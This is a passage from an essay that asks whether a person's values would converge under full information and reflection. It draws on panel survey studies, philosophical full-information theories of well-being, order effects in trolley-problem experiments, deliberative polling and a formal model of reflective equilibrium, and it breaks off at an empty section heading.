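Suppose a survey asks Mira to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly she agrees that ageing parents should live with their children. She says 4 in 2008 and 2 in 2010. If she has changed her mind, the best guess for her 2012 answer is 2. If she has a settled opinion and her answers vary around it, the best guess is 3, the average of the two.

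Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used this difference to test two models of how adults change:

updating: yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ

settled: yₜ = U + vₜ

Here y is a person's answer at time t, v is whatever has influenced her since the last survey, and U is her baseline. Each influence becomes part of the starting point for the next answer in the updating model, but disappears in the settled model. Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 questions that the same adults answered three times over four years between 2006 and 2014 in the General Social Survey, a large American survey.

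One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion if she became pregnant as a result of rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered all three times, 257 gave a different answer the second time. If all of them had settled opinions, about half, or 129, would be expected to repeat the new answer in the third survey. In fact 147 did. This suggests that about 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the total, had changed their minds for good.

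Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change on about 40 per cent of the questions. For most of the 183 questions, they estimate that less than 1 per cent of adults made a lasting change within two years. A different statistical method, applied to more than 500 questions from the same survey, gives even stronger support to the settled model.

Some people did change, especially the young. Evidence of lasting change in general political views and in whether people can be trusted disappeared after the age of 30. Adults of all ages changed their views on gay rights, which politicians were debating intensely at the time. Changes in behaviour such as going to church also tended to last, perhaps because someone who joins a church makes friends there who expect to see her again. Older people changed more than younger ones on a few questions, including whether ageing parents should live with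 their children. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that people may not have to think about such things until later in life. Even Mira's view of family duty might therefore not settle until her mother needs help.

Rare changes can also add up. If 1 per cent of people make a lasting change every two years, and everyone is equally likely to do so each time, about 18 per cent will have changed after forty years. Measurement error looks just like temporary change, so it can hide some lasting change. The method also does not count a shift that moves everyone equally in the same direction. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses data from six surveys that followed people for much longer, and argues for a mixture of early influence and a continuing possibility of change, particularly after major life events.

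### The circle of values

Many of these survey questions are about particular issues, and a person may change her mind about abortion law without caring about anything new. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed a way to measure more general aims. He distinguished ten types of value and arranged them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. They form four groups:

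| Group | Values in it | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |
| Openness to change | self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | Conservation |
| Self-transcendence | benevolence, universalism (concern for all people and for nature) | Self-enhancement |
| Self-enhancement | achievement, power | Self-transcendence |

Schwartz found much the same pattern in surveys of many countries. People who prioritize tradition tend to give excitement a low priority, whether they live in a village or a city. The pattern does not fit perfectly. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues tested three questionnaires on 1,027 Germans and found all four groups of values, but self-direction was somewhat separate from stimulation and hedonism.

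The order of priority differs from person to person. Village Mira puts conservation first and city Mira puts openness first, but both would recognise the same conflict between tradition and novelty. That conflict limits the combinations of values a person is likely to have, but it does not favour any one place on the circle. It may simply be practical, since nobody can keep a fast and try a new restaurant on the same evening.

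Priorities also change in adulthood. Smallenbroek and colleagues analysed 242 highly educated German peace activists and sympathisers, who answered questions about their values every three and a half years from an average age of 28 to 46. On a scale from 0 to 8, conservation rose from 4.67 to 5.16 and self-transcendence from 6.19 to 6.41. Openness fell slightly and then recovered, while self-enhancement declined. In a representative sample of 19,566 Germans, all four values changed until about age 40.

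In *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, Smallenbroek and Stanciu studied 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 over eleven years. Participants' values kept changing until late adulthood, though younger people's changed more. Smallenbroek and Stanciu interpret this as maturing, in which people take on work and family roles and become fuller members of their society.

These results fit better with Kiley and Vaisey's than they first appear to. Although the average German activist changed, those who valued something more than their peers usually still did so at the next survey, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.69. These correlations probably understate how stable people are. Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite a correlation of only 0.75 between people's answers to questions about their values given twice within six weeks, too short a time for most of them to have changed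 much. Differences between people accounted for a little over half of the variation in the activists' answers. The rest came from changes in the same person's answers over time, but steady trends explained only a small part of those changes.

A trend that everyone shares need not bring people closer together. If conservation rises by half a point in both of Mira's lives between 28 and 46, the two Miras will be as far apart as before. They would converge only if the one who began lower gained more.

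### One endpoint or several

Even if adults rarely change their basic values, it doesn't follow that each person has one set of values that is really hers. By the age of thirty, Mira might reach the same values in every life she could lead, or different values in different lives, and in either case keep them. A survey that followed her from thirty to seventy would find equally steady answers in both cases, because it would cover only one of her lives.

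In Kiley and Vaisey's settled model, U is the baseline a person brings to the first survey. The model does not explain where U came from. It could come from her genes, her grandmother or a friend she happened to sit beside at school. One would expect stability in adulthood from the kind of process described earlier, in which a person's starting point decides which of several long-run results she reaches.

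Identical twins offer a partial test. If researchers measured their values often enough to average out the errors, and the twins still differed by the same amount at forty, fifty and sixty, that would be good evidence of (b), because the same genes would have led to more than one lasting result. If the differences shrank, the case for a single result would be stronger. The twin studies of economic preferences described above mostly show how much twins differ, not how long the differences last.

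Neither result would settle (c), the claim that the differences would survive full information and careful reflection. An opinion can last a lifetime simply because nothing challenges it, like village Mira's hatred of the people across the river.

### Countries and generations

Two large studies seem to disagree about whether people around the world are becoming more alike. Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analysed answers that 406,185 people in 76 countries gave to the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022. For each of 40 questions about values, they measured how widely the countries' average answers were spread. The spread increased for 27 of the 40.

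Countries diverged most on questions about tolerance and obedience. Their differences over whether homosexuality is justifiable more than doubled. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan. The main division was between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, while countries in the same region became more alike. The divergence slowed over time.

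Kotschy and Sunde (2024), in *Have Preferences Become More Similar Worldwide?*, studied patience, willingness to take risks, trust and prosociality, using data on more than 450,000 people from 118 countries and territories. For each pair of countries, they compared the average level of each trait among people born in the same decade. The average difference between countries in patience was 8 per cent smaller among people born in the 1980s than among those born in the 1950s, and the differences in the other traits were 9 to 13 per cent smaller. Differences between people in the same country stayed about the same, or grew slightly in the case of patience.

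These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. A Pakistani and an Australian may become more alike in their willingness to wait for money while their views on divorce move further apart. Kotschy and Sunde deliberately left out most questions about values and attitudes, which they consider more likely to change over a person's life and harder to interpret in terms of economic decisions.

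Jackson and Medvedev compared earlier surveys with later ones, while Kotschy and Sunde compared people born earlier with people born later. Two countries could move further apart on an attitude between surveys even if, in each survey, the gap is smaller among people born later. For example, they might be 12 points apart among old people and 8 among the young in 1990, then 20 and 14 points apart in 2020.

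Kotschy and Sunde think the convergence they found is probably related to children growing up in more similar conditions. If so, it is further evidence that conditions shape preferences. If the village came to resemble the city, the two possible Miras might both grow up willing to borrow, whereas the opposite change might have led them to agree just as firmly that borrowing against land is foolish.

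Convergence of this kind therefore cannot show whether people would agree on reflection, and neither can the divergence between Australia and Pakistan, since some of that divergence may depend on differences in wealth or in beliefs about the effects of divorce. A test would have to give people with different histories the same information and plenty of time to think, and then see whether their values moved closer together.

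## Whether fully informed versions of one person would agree

Nobody has run such a test, and nobody could run it with complete information, so philosophers have had to argue about the result. Most of them were studying what makes something good for a person, not upbringing, and many answered that it is whatever she would want for herself if she knew enough. If Mira would want the same things after learning everything, whichever life she began from, then claim (c) is false of her.

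### Advice from a better-informed self

The simplest theory of this kind is that whatever a person desires is good for her. It fails when she is badly informed. She may want a drug because she hasn't heard about its long-term effects, or refuse pineapple she would love because she has never tasted it. John Stuart Mill's remedy was to ask people who know both options. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes the underlying idea that if a person is fully acquainted with two options and, leaving morality aside, prefers one of them for its own sake, that one is better for her.

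Richard Brandt turned this into a test for desires in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). Murphy (1999) quotes him as calling a desire rational if it would survive or result from "cognitive psychotherapy", his term for the whole process of confronting desires with relevant information. Once Village Mira knew what was in the file about the tannery, she would no longer hate the people across the river, but she might still want to house her parents.

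But a person who knew everything could be very different from the person she started as. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving difficult theorems. That self's desire to work on a hard problem is weak evidence about what a good life for the labourer would be. Peter Railton (1986) avoided this difficulty by treating the informed self as an adviser. On this account, what is good for the labourer is what his informed self would want him to want, given his actual situation.

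Brandt's and Railton's tests allow different people to want different things, but they need a definite answer for each person. Shemmer points out that on Railton's account, the procedure is our only way of saying what someone's good consists in, so if the procedure has no definite result, neither does the account. One might expect a definite result because the procedure begins with one person and adds one set of facts.

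### The claim that everyone would agree

Michael Smith made a much stronger claim in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He argued that all fully rational agents would converge in their desires, and that if they didn't, nobody would have any reason to do anything. Smith counts an agent as fully rational if they have every relevant true belief and no false ones, deliberate correctly, are free of conditions such as depression, and have desires that fit together. If he was right, the two Miras would agree with each other and with every other possible fully rational agent.

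Smith did not expect everyone to like the same drinks. He prefers beer to wine, but he agrees that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to go to the bar with the good wine. People with different tastes can therefore agree about what someone with a given taste has reason to do. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, shows how much they would still have to agree on. He borrows a distinction between tastes and ideals from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he ever comes to like it, so his dislike is a taste. He also opposes cruelty, which is an ideal because he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be.

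Both Miras could treat devotional songs as a matter of taste, but family duty is harder to treat that way. Village Mira wants to house her parents even in a future where she has stopped wanting to, while city Mira thinks a daughter should do it if she feels like it. To converge in Smith's sense, they would have to agree about which of their preferences are only tastes, and then agree in all their ideals, including personal ideals that a person doesn't expect anyone else to share.

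Smith's main reason for optimism was that moral argument tends to produce agreement. He thought the best explanation was that people who argue well are discovering, by reasoning alone, moral truths that are far from obvious. He added that argument had helped settle past disputes that once looked as hopeless as today's.

Sobel replies that many of the arguments that produced agreement were bad. They contained factual and logical errors, or they worked because the speaker was charismatic or the listeners were in no position to object. Often the two sides shared an education and a moral vocabulary, so they already agreed about a great deal before they argued. Religious authority also produced much of the agreement, and Smith himself thinks that religion held moral reasoning back. To support his claim, Smith would need cases in which people from radically different cultures came to agree because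 of accurate information and sound reasoning.

Sobel also rejects the idea that reasons depend on convergence. Someone who likes chocolate ice cream more than vanilla has a reason to choose it, whatever other rational beings would want. On Smith's view, if rational beings' desires did not converge, nobody would have a reason even to avoid pain.

Thirty years later, in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) concedes that his defence of convergence failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each study the other's premises and reject them on grounds they find satisfactory. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who wants the best total outcome, and Shcanlon a contractualist, who favours principles that people could justify to one another. Smith cannot use the moral facts to decide whether either has reasoned badly, because he was relying on the agreement of ideal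 reasoners to show that there are any moral facts.

The two Miras could be in the same position, since their shared genes would not settle which premises either of them should trust. Still, the failure of Smith's argument doesn't show that they would disagree. One person's possible selves might converge even if humanity does not, so the case against a single endpoint for Mira needs a separate argument.

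### An argument from the order of experience

Here is one such argument:

1. What is good for a person is what they would want if they were fully informed.
2. A person can get some of this information only by living through experiences, in some order.
3. The order can alter the resulting wants, even when the final information is the same.
4. No order is privileged without appeal to values the person already has.
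5. So the account gives no single answer to what is good for the person.

Steps 2 to 4 matter even to someone who rejects step 1. If they are true, Mira may have several endpoints, whether or not those endpoints determine what is good for her.

The philosopher David Enoch has challenged step 1 by asking why anyone who bases a person's good on her desires should want to improve the desires first. We put a new battery in a watch because we want it to show the right time, and the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery would do no harm. Enoch argues that, in the same way, it makes sense to improve a person's desires only if they are a means of detecting what is good for her regardless of what she desires.

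Sobel (2009) answers that information improves a desire for a different reason. Somebody who wants to marry her high school sweetheart has a picture of that marriage. If she pictures it wrongly, she wants something that the wedding won't give her. With better information, she would be responding to the marriage she would really have. This seems a good answer, and it also explains why experience counts as information, since she needs to know what an option would be like.

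### Information that only a life can give

L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience supports the second step. *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* (Randell, 2023) describes the two kinds of transformative experience that Paul distinguishes. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person what something is like when she could not have learned this beforehand. The standard example is tasting a durian, a fruit with a unique flavour. An experience is personally transformative if it changes something central to who she is, such as her values. Having a child can be transformative in both ways.

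In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel considered three ways an ideal self might find out what all of Mira's possible lives are like.

The first is by report, where somebody describes each life to her in as much detail as she likes. But if Paul is right about durians, a description will leave out some of what village Mira knows about nursing a parent, or what city Mira knows about losing a business.

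The second way is to live the lives one after another. But her experience of each life would affect how she experienced the next. Village Mira has never known anything but the village, so a woman who arrived there after forty years in a city would learn what village life is like for a former city dweller, not what it is like for Village Mira.

The third is to erase her memory between lives and restore all of it at the end. She then comes to each life fresh, so this version avoids the problem of order better than the others. But at the end she remembers being certain that a daughter owes her parents a home, and being equally certain that she doesn't. Neither life gives her a neutral point of view from which to judge between these memories. Shemmer attributes this objection to both Sobel and the philosopher Connie Rosati. To compare two ways of experiencing something, the ideal self would have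 to occupy both points of view at once, and occupying one excludes the other.

Richard Pettigrew's reply to Paul might seem to make living the lives unnecessary. He says people can treat their own future values as one more thing they are uncertain about, and use decision theory to choose as they would under any other uncertainty. Suppose village Mira learns that 80 per cent of women like her who moved to the city came to rate their new lives at 9 out of 10, while the rest rated them at 4. Her expected rating is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8, and she can use that number to decide without knowing what city life is like.

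This is sensible advice for village Mira. It doesn't tell us what she would want if she were fully informed. Even if she could predict her own rating with certainty, she would know only that city Mira gives city life a 9, and she might also know that village Mira gives it a 3. More statistics won't tell her which of these ratings to adopt. (Pettigrew's further proposal is to give each of a person's selves a weight and add up their utilities, which raises the question of where the weights come from.)

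The second step is true of some information, but its importance is easy to overstate. For example, people can know that freedom is better than prison without having been imprisoned. Experience that words cannot convey matters most when the options are about equally good, or when they differ mainly in how it feels to live them, as when someone is deciding whether to enter a religious vocation or become a parent.

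### Whether the adviser is still Mira

Rosati's other objection, as Shemmer reports it, is that a person may learn what her fully informed self wants for her and remain unmoved, because she denies that this self is really her. The information might have changed its personality and given it traits she would find repugnant. Rosati is not sure how strong this objection is. She allows that the informed self's reactions could have authority even if it is not the same person in the ordinary sense, provided they address the concerns that led the person to seek a better-informed view.

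People give their future selves different amounts of authority on different subjects. The blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* illustrates this with three choices. In the first, you love Disney's water parks and could pay £100 to join a 20-year waiting list for a new one, but you know you will have lost interest by then, so you shouldn't pay. In the second, you are a liberal who expects to drift to the right, and you can choose now which immigration policy your country will have in 20 years. According to the post, you should choose the liberal one. In the third, you can accept a dream job abroad that starts in 20 years, but by then a new friendship will mean more to you than the job. Here both your present and your future wants seem to count.

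Gibbard's distinction explains the first two answers. The future self decides about water parks because they are a matter of taste, but has no say about immigration because you hold your present view as an ideal. If somebody told village Mira that her fully informed self no longer believed a daughter owes her parents a home, she would probably see this as similar to the drift to the right. City Mira might see it as closer to losing interest in water parks. So a person may need to consult her present values before she can decide whether to listen to the adviser.

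### The same facts and different wants

Two people who know the same things may still want different things. Shemmer mentions an informed self that goes through a religious conversion which its information permits but does not require. If the facts permit two responses, something else must determine which one a person has, and one possibility is the order in which she learned the facts.

Village Mira could spend her ten years in the city before or after her ten years of reading theology. If she reads first, she may see the loneliness of the city as what happens to people who have forgotten God. If she moves first, she may get used to living among unbelievers, and later read the theologians as describing a comfort she has learned to do without. Either way she will have read the same books and lived in the same city, but she could end up devout only if she reads first.

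This is only a story, and it has a hidden difficulty. If the city feels different to someone who has read theology, the two versions of Mira have not had the same experiences. One knows what the city is like for a believer and the other knows what it is like before reading any theology, so they do not have the same final information and step 3 does not apply to them. Neither can get the missing experience by going back, because she would no longer be arriving for the first time.

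A defender of the argument can accept this, because the account has a problem either way. If the order of experiences changes what they are like, nobody can collect all the information in one continuous life. If it doesn't, full information is possible but may not be enough, because order may still affect what a person does with it.

Sobel describes a careful comparison of ice cream flavours in which people cleanse their palates between tastings and researchers vary the order, so that a lingering taste of toothpaste, for example, doesn't distort the result. This method works because tasters can remove the effects of what they tasted earlier, and because we assume they have a preference that those effects only obscure. People can't remove the effects of living in a city for ten years in the same way. And if the order of Mira's experiences helps to create her values, there may be no underlying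 preference that varying the order could reveal.

Step 3 is also only the claim that the order *can* alter the result. Ten experiences can come in 3,628,800 orders. If even one of these led to different values, Mira would strictly speaking have more than one endpoint, but few people would care if all the other orders led to the same values. The argument therefore shows that full information does not guarantee a single answer. The number of answers depends on how people respond to information, which cannot be deduced from the definition of a full-information account.

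Finally, complete information would include the facts about order. Devout Mira would know that she would have lost her faith if she had moved before she read. She might shrug, or she might start to hold her faith less firmly, and if both versions did the latter, they would move closer together. (Whether the origin of a conviction is a good reason to doubt it is a separate question.)

### Which order is the right one

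A defender of full-information accounts could reject step 4 and say that one way of becoming informed is better than the rest. Critics of idealization have found problems with each of the three kinds of reason the defender could give.

He might choose the procedure without consulting Mira. The most promising rule is that she should end up with all the facts, because someone who has them will not choose the wrong means to her ends. But she would end up with all the facts whatever order she learned them in, so this rule doesn't determine the order. It also doesn't settle whether she should reflect calmly or while deeply moved, or how far she should trust a simple principle when it conflicts with a strong conviction. Scientists have some reason to prefer simple theories if simple theories are more often true, but that is no reason to prefer simple values unless there is a truth about values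 too.

He might instead use Mira's actual attitudes to determine how she should reflect. Village Mira may trust only reflection that begins with prayer, while city Mira may trust whatever survives an argument with strangers. However, most people have never considered whether to read theology before or after moving to a city, and someone who did might give a different answer each week. It is also unclear why Mira's opinions about how to reflect should take priority over her opinions about her parents, which she holds far more strongly. And if her present attitudes determine the right procedure, she cannot be wrong about it, even if she chooses one that keeps her from learning any unwelcome fact.

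The third option is to use the procedure Mira would choose if she had reflected properly. But we were trying to settle what counts as reflecting properly. The version of Mira who read first may well approve of reading first, since it led her to God, and the version who moved first may be just as grateful that she did. If each version approves of the procedure that produced her, their approval can't tell us which procedure to use. We could ask a still more reflective Mira to choose, but she would also have reflected in some particular way, so the same problem would arise.

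Step 4 therefore looks sound, at least if there is no independent truth about values. But the conclusion does not quite follow, because Step 4 allows that the values a person already has may favor one procedure over others. If village Mira has firm views about how to reflect, and a defender is content to rely on them, she may have a single endpoint. City Mira may also have one, and it may be different. Mira's endpoint would then not depend on the path she takes through reflection, but it would still depend on the life she lived beforehand.

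### Settling for less

Some philosophers still tie a person's good to what she would want if informed, but they don't require full information, or they accept that there may be no single answer to what she would want.

Shemmer considers four readings of Railton's account and finds only one that is both coherent and definite. On this reading, the informed self may recommend a desire only if the actual person could have good reason to adopt it on hearing the advice, meaning a justification that she, or someone she could reasonably trust, would be able to grasp. If her glass contains petrol instead of gin, the advice not to drink it easily meets this condition, because she already wants to live. The religious conversion does not meet it, because the facts don't require it. This condition would remove much of the dependence on order, since the informed self could not recommend desires it acquired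 without a reason it could give her.

Shemmer offers this reading as a criticism, because it excludes too much. Suppose someone has eaten only chocolate ice cream, and her informed self has tried vanilla and loves it. The informed self cannot justify vanilla by anything she already wants. Shemmer thinks it would be circular to appeal to the pleasure vanilla would give her, because these theories set out to explain pleasure and well-being in terms of desire. On this reading, then, vanilla is not good for her, although most of us would say that it was. Similarly, the pleasure of running a business would not be part of village Mira's good unless it served a goal she already had, such as feeding her parents. Because this kind of advice starts from existing goals, it would correct the two Miras' factual mistakes but otherwise leave them roughly as far apart as before.

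In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) calls the version of these theories that requires complete information and unlimited mental abilities untenable. He defends a less demanding version, in which a preference counts if it rests on accurate information about the available options and is reasonably consistent. How much information a person needs can vary with the choice she faces.

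Fumagalli also accepts that the result may be a range. He cites the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, who count one option as clearly better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. By this rule, nursing and surveying are both clearly better for eighteen-year-old Mira than her uncle's shop, because she would always choose either over the shop. The rule doesn't rank nursing against surveying if her choice between them depends on which she heard about first. Many everyday concepts have unclear cases like this and are still useful.

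This is a good reply for an economist who has to evaluate a policy, but it helps less with claim (c). When a person learns a little accurate information instead of a vast amount, there are fewer opportunities for the order of learning to matter, but more of the person's upbringing also stays in place. Village Mira could know all about the jobs on offer and still have every value she learned from her grandmother.

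Others may expect the paths to lead to similar values. It is hard to think of a sequence of true information and ordinary experience that would make Mira indifferent to whether her parents starve. Human beings share needs for food, company and safety, and if most paths strengthen the same attachments, her final values might differ little. This is more plausible for such basic concerns than for piety or the exact duties of a daughter. It is also a prediction about psychology, so the relevant evidence is how people's values change when they reflect and what happens in formal models of reflection.

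A realist, who thinks that there are truths about value which don't depend on what anyone wants, can reject the argument at the first step. On this view, Enoch's comparison with the watch is exactly right. If two watches show different times, at least one is wrong. Likewise, if devout Mira and her unbelieving counterpart disagree about how to live, at least one of them may have been misled, and the best order of experiences is whichever one leads to the truth. There could then be a single answer even if Mira's informed selves never agreed on it. But this doesn't settle which of them is right, and each can explain the other's error to her own satisfaction, as Shinger and Shcanlon can.

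Smith now hopes to avoid that stalemate by starting from what it is to be an agent instead of from moral convictions. For some kinds of thing, what the thing is determines what makes it a good one. A parasite lives off its host, so the better parasite is the one that does this more successfully. Smith thinks that agents can be ranked similarly, by how well they know the world and act on their reasons, and that an account of the best agents implies moral obligations that bind every agent capable of reflection. If he is right, both Miras have the same obligations, including whatever they owe their parents. They could still disagree about anything morality leaves optional, such as whether to start another business after losing the first.

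## What happens when people and formal models reflect

Argument alone could not settle whether Mira's informed selves would agree, but there is some evidence about how reflection works. Researchers have studied people thinking about moral questions for a few minutes or a weekend, and have run thousands of computer simulations of a simplified form of reflection.

### Adjusting judgements and principles

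Reflective equilibrium is the name of a method as well as of the state it aims at. According to Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, Nelson Goodman first proposed the method as a way to justify rules of inference. John Rawls later named it and used it to defend his theory of justice. It goes roughly like this:

1. Start with the judgements you already hold on some subject.
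2. Look for a few principles that would explain them.
3. Find the places where the principles and the judgements conflict.
4. Change one or the other.
5. Repeat until they fit together.

Village Mira judges that she owes her parents a home and that her neighbour Tomas owes one to his. She explains both judgements with the principle that children owe a home to the parents who raised them. Then she thinks of her cousin Lena, whose father raised her but beat her throughout her childhood, and she is sure that Lena owes him nothing.

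Mira now has to revise either the principle or her judgement about Lena. She could keep the principle and conclude that Lena must take her father in after all, or she could keep her judgement and limit the principle to parents who treated their children well. Limiting the principle would also affect Tomas, who may then owe nothing to his father, who never hit him but ignored him for years. Mira can reach an equilibrium either way.

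If she keeps whichever belief she is more confident of, as seems natural, her choice still depends on her life history, because that history shaped her confidence. If everyone around her had taken a father's right to beat his children for granted, she might have been surer of the principle than of her judgement about Lena. She also can't simply trust particular judgements over general ones, since people can be just as firmly convinced of a general claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Rawls as saying that people have considered judgements at all levels of generality.

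### The order of moral cases

In three versions of a thought experiment, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person instead. In Push, the only way to stop it is to push a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. In Drop, someone can pull a lever that drops a person through a trapdoor into its path. Most people judge Push more harshly than Switch.

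Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, varied the order in which professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities read cases like these. Order affected all three groups about equally. *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) reports their second experiment, which tested whether expertise or reflection would reduce the effect. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each read Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order, and rated the action in each case from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

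Participants gave Switch an average rating of 3.2 when they read it first and 4.2 when they read it second. The ratings of Push and Drop changed less, by 0.3 and 0.5. People who had just condemned pushing the hiker seem to have become more suspicious of diverting the boxcar. The share of participants who gave Switch and Push the same rating was 24 per cent when Switch came first and 45 per cent when Push came first.

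The order of the cases affected the philosophers about as much as the other academics. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent rated both their cases the same when Switch came first, and 56 per cent did when it came second. This shift was larger than among the other philosophers, but the comparison included only 99 specialists and the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about such cases were no less affected.

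The experimenters also told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, typically 98 seconds on the first case and 66 on the second. The order of the cases still affected their answers just as much.

The evidence about principles is weaker. According to the doctrine of double effect, killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving others. This would explain why Push is worse than Switch, because in Push the hiker's body stops the boxcar. In the 2012 experiment, 62 per cent of philosophers accepted the doctrine after one order of cases and 46 per cent after the other. The 2015 experiment did not replicate this difference. In that experiment, 59 per cent accepted the doctrine when Switch came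 first and 62 per cent when it came second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that only 66 of the philosophers took part under conditions close to the original ones, too few for a proper comparison. They did find that reading Push rather than Drop affected philosophers' views on another principle, about whether harming someone face to face is worse than harming them less directly.

The effect of order on judgements about cases is better established. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, says later research has confirmed it. But the effect may be fairly limited. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that order changes only people's judgements of actions they normally find acceptable, and only right after they have read about an unacceptable one. The 2015 results mostly fit this, since judgements of Switch shifted most, but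 judgements of Push and Drop also shifted a little.

In these experiments, people who read the same two cases disagreed about them because they read them in different orders. One would expect this kind of result if claim (c) is true and the effects of history survive full information and reflection. But even the participants who were told to reflect thought for only a minute or two, and a single questionnaire cannot show whether the effect would last until the next day. Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by their results and still suspect that the order would not sway people with enough expertise. For example, they don't expect that it would change the answer of Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote a famous article on the trolley problem.

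They also tested the effect of wording. Participants imagined a disaster threatening 800 people, and chose between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Among philosophers, 32 per cent chose the gamble when the options described how many people would be saved, compared with 79 per cent when they described how many would die. The wording had less effect when participants answered a second, similar problem with the opposite description. Perhaps some of them noticed that the descriptions were equivalent, in which case more reflection might remove the effect entirely. Or they may just have wanted to be consistent with their first answer, in which case the wording they happened to see first would keep influencing them.

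### A weekend of discussion

Deliberative polls, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, give people more time and information. Organisers survey a random sample of the public and give them balanced briefing papers. The participants spend a weekend or so discussing the issues in small groups and questioning experts who disagree with one another, then take the same survey again.

Opposing sides sometimes move closer together after discussion. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin and colleagues (2021) studied more than 500 American voters who spent a long weekend discussing five national issues. Democrats and Republicans ended up less divided on policy and disliked each other less. However, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin and colleagues (2022) examined 21 deliberative polls and found only a faint tendency for members of a discussion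 group to become more alike. These findings are compatible, because the average views of two parties can move closer together while people within each party move further apart.

People may also come to agree on what a dispute is about while still disagreeing on the answer. Suppose the question is who should care for the elderly, and the options are families, the state, or families with help from the state. If everyone sees these as points on a scale from family to state, people at either end will prefer the mixed option to the opposite extreme, so nobody will rank the mixed option last. List and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, found that deliberation brought people's rankings closer to this pattern, especially on issues that had received less public attention. The two Miras could also agree that they are arguing about how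 much a family should do, and still give opposite answers.

Participants may have changed their beliefs about a policy's effects rather than their values. Disagreement that remains after a weekend is also poor evidence for (c), because a weekend is very short compared with unlimited reflection.

Even real agreement may come from social pressure. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people had to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. Participants repeated the wrong answer about a third of the time, although people who judged the lines alone almost never made a mistake. Someone in a discussion group may likewise drop an opinion because everyone else seems to reject it. A private survey afterwards makes it easier to dissent, but it won't help someone who has already started to doubt herself because she was outnumbered.

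Researchers could separate the influence of other people from that of information by assigning participants to groups at random and giving every group the same material. If each group then settled on a different view, the influence of its members on one another would explain the differences. A participant like Mira who adopted her group's view would have adopted a different view in another group.

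### A formal model of reflection

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turns the method of reflective equilibrium into rules that a computer program can follow. The model starts with a fixed list of sentences on some topic, their negations and the logical connections between them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. Her theory is a set of sentences that serve as principles, and its content is everything that follows from them. The theory must be consistent, though her commitments may contain hidden contradictions.

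The model scores each combination of commitments and theory on three measures:

- Account (A) is how closely the content of the theory matches the commitments.
- Systematicity (S) is higher when the theory has few principles and a lot follows from them.
- Faithfulness (F) is how far the current commitments preserve the ones she started with.

The total score is a weighted sum, in which the three weights add up to 1:

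Z = α_A·A + α_S·S + α_F·F

The program alternates between two steps. It picks the theory that gives the highest total score with the commitments held fixed, then picks the commitments that give the highest total score with that theory held fixed. It stops when neither step changes anything, which always happens eventually because there are finitely many combinations and no step can lower the score. We therefore can't use the model to learn whether human reflection ever settles. A real person might keep changing her mind as she went back over old arguments.

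*Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel, 2023) gives an example with three starting commitments. A judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, a bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five, and nobody may shove a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. One available principle is that a person must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else. It explains the first and last commitments but contradicts the one about diverting the trolley. With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the program adopts the principle and gives up that commitment.

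The weights can decide a conflict like this. Suppose, using invented scores simpler than the model's own, that adopting the principle scores 1 for account, 1 for systematicity and 0.7 for faithfulness, because it means giving up a starting commitment. Keeping all three judgements, with a separate rule for each, scores 1, 0.5 and 1. With Freivogel's weights, adopting the principle wins by 0.97 to 0.825. If we swap the weights for systematicity and faithfulness, keeping the judgements wins by 0.95 to 0.895.

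Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method should fix the weights, whether they should vary with the topic, or whether each person should choose her own. If each person chooses, her upbringing can also influence the result through her choice of weights. The two Miras might start with the same commitments and still reach different endpoints because one had learned to admire tidy principles and the other to distrust them.

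### How often the model's results agree

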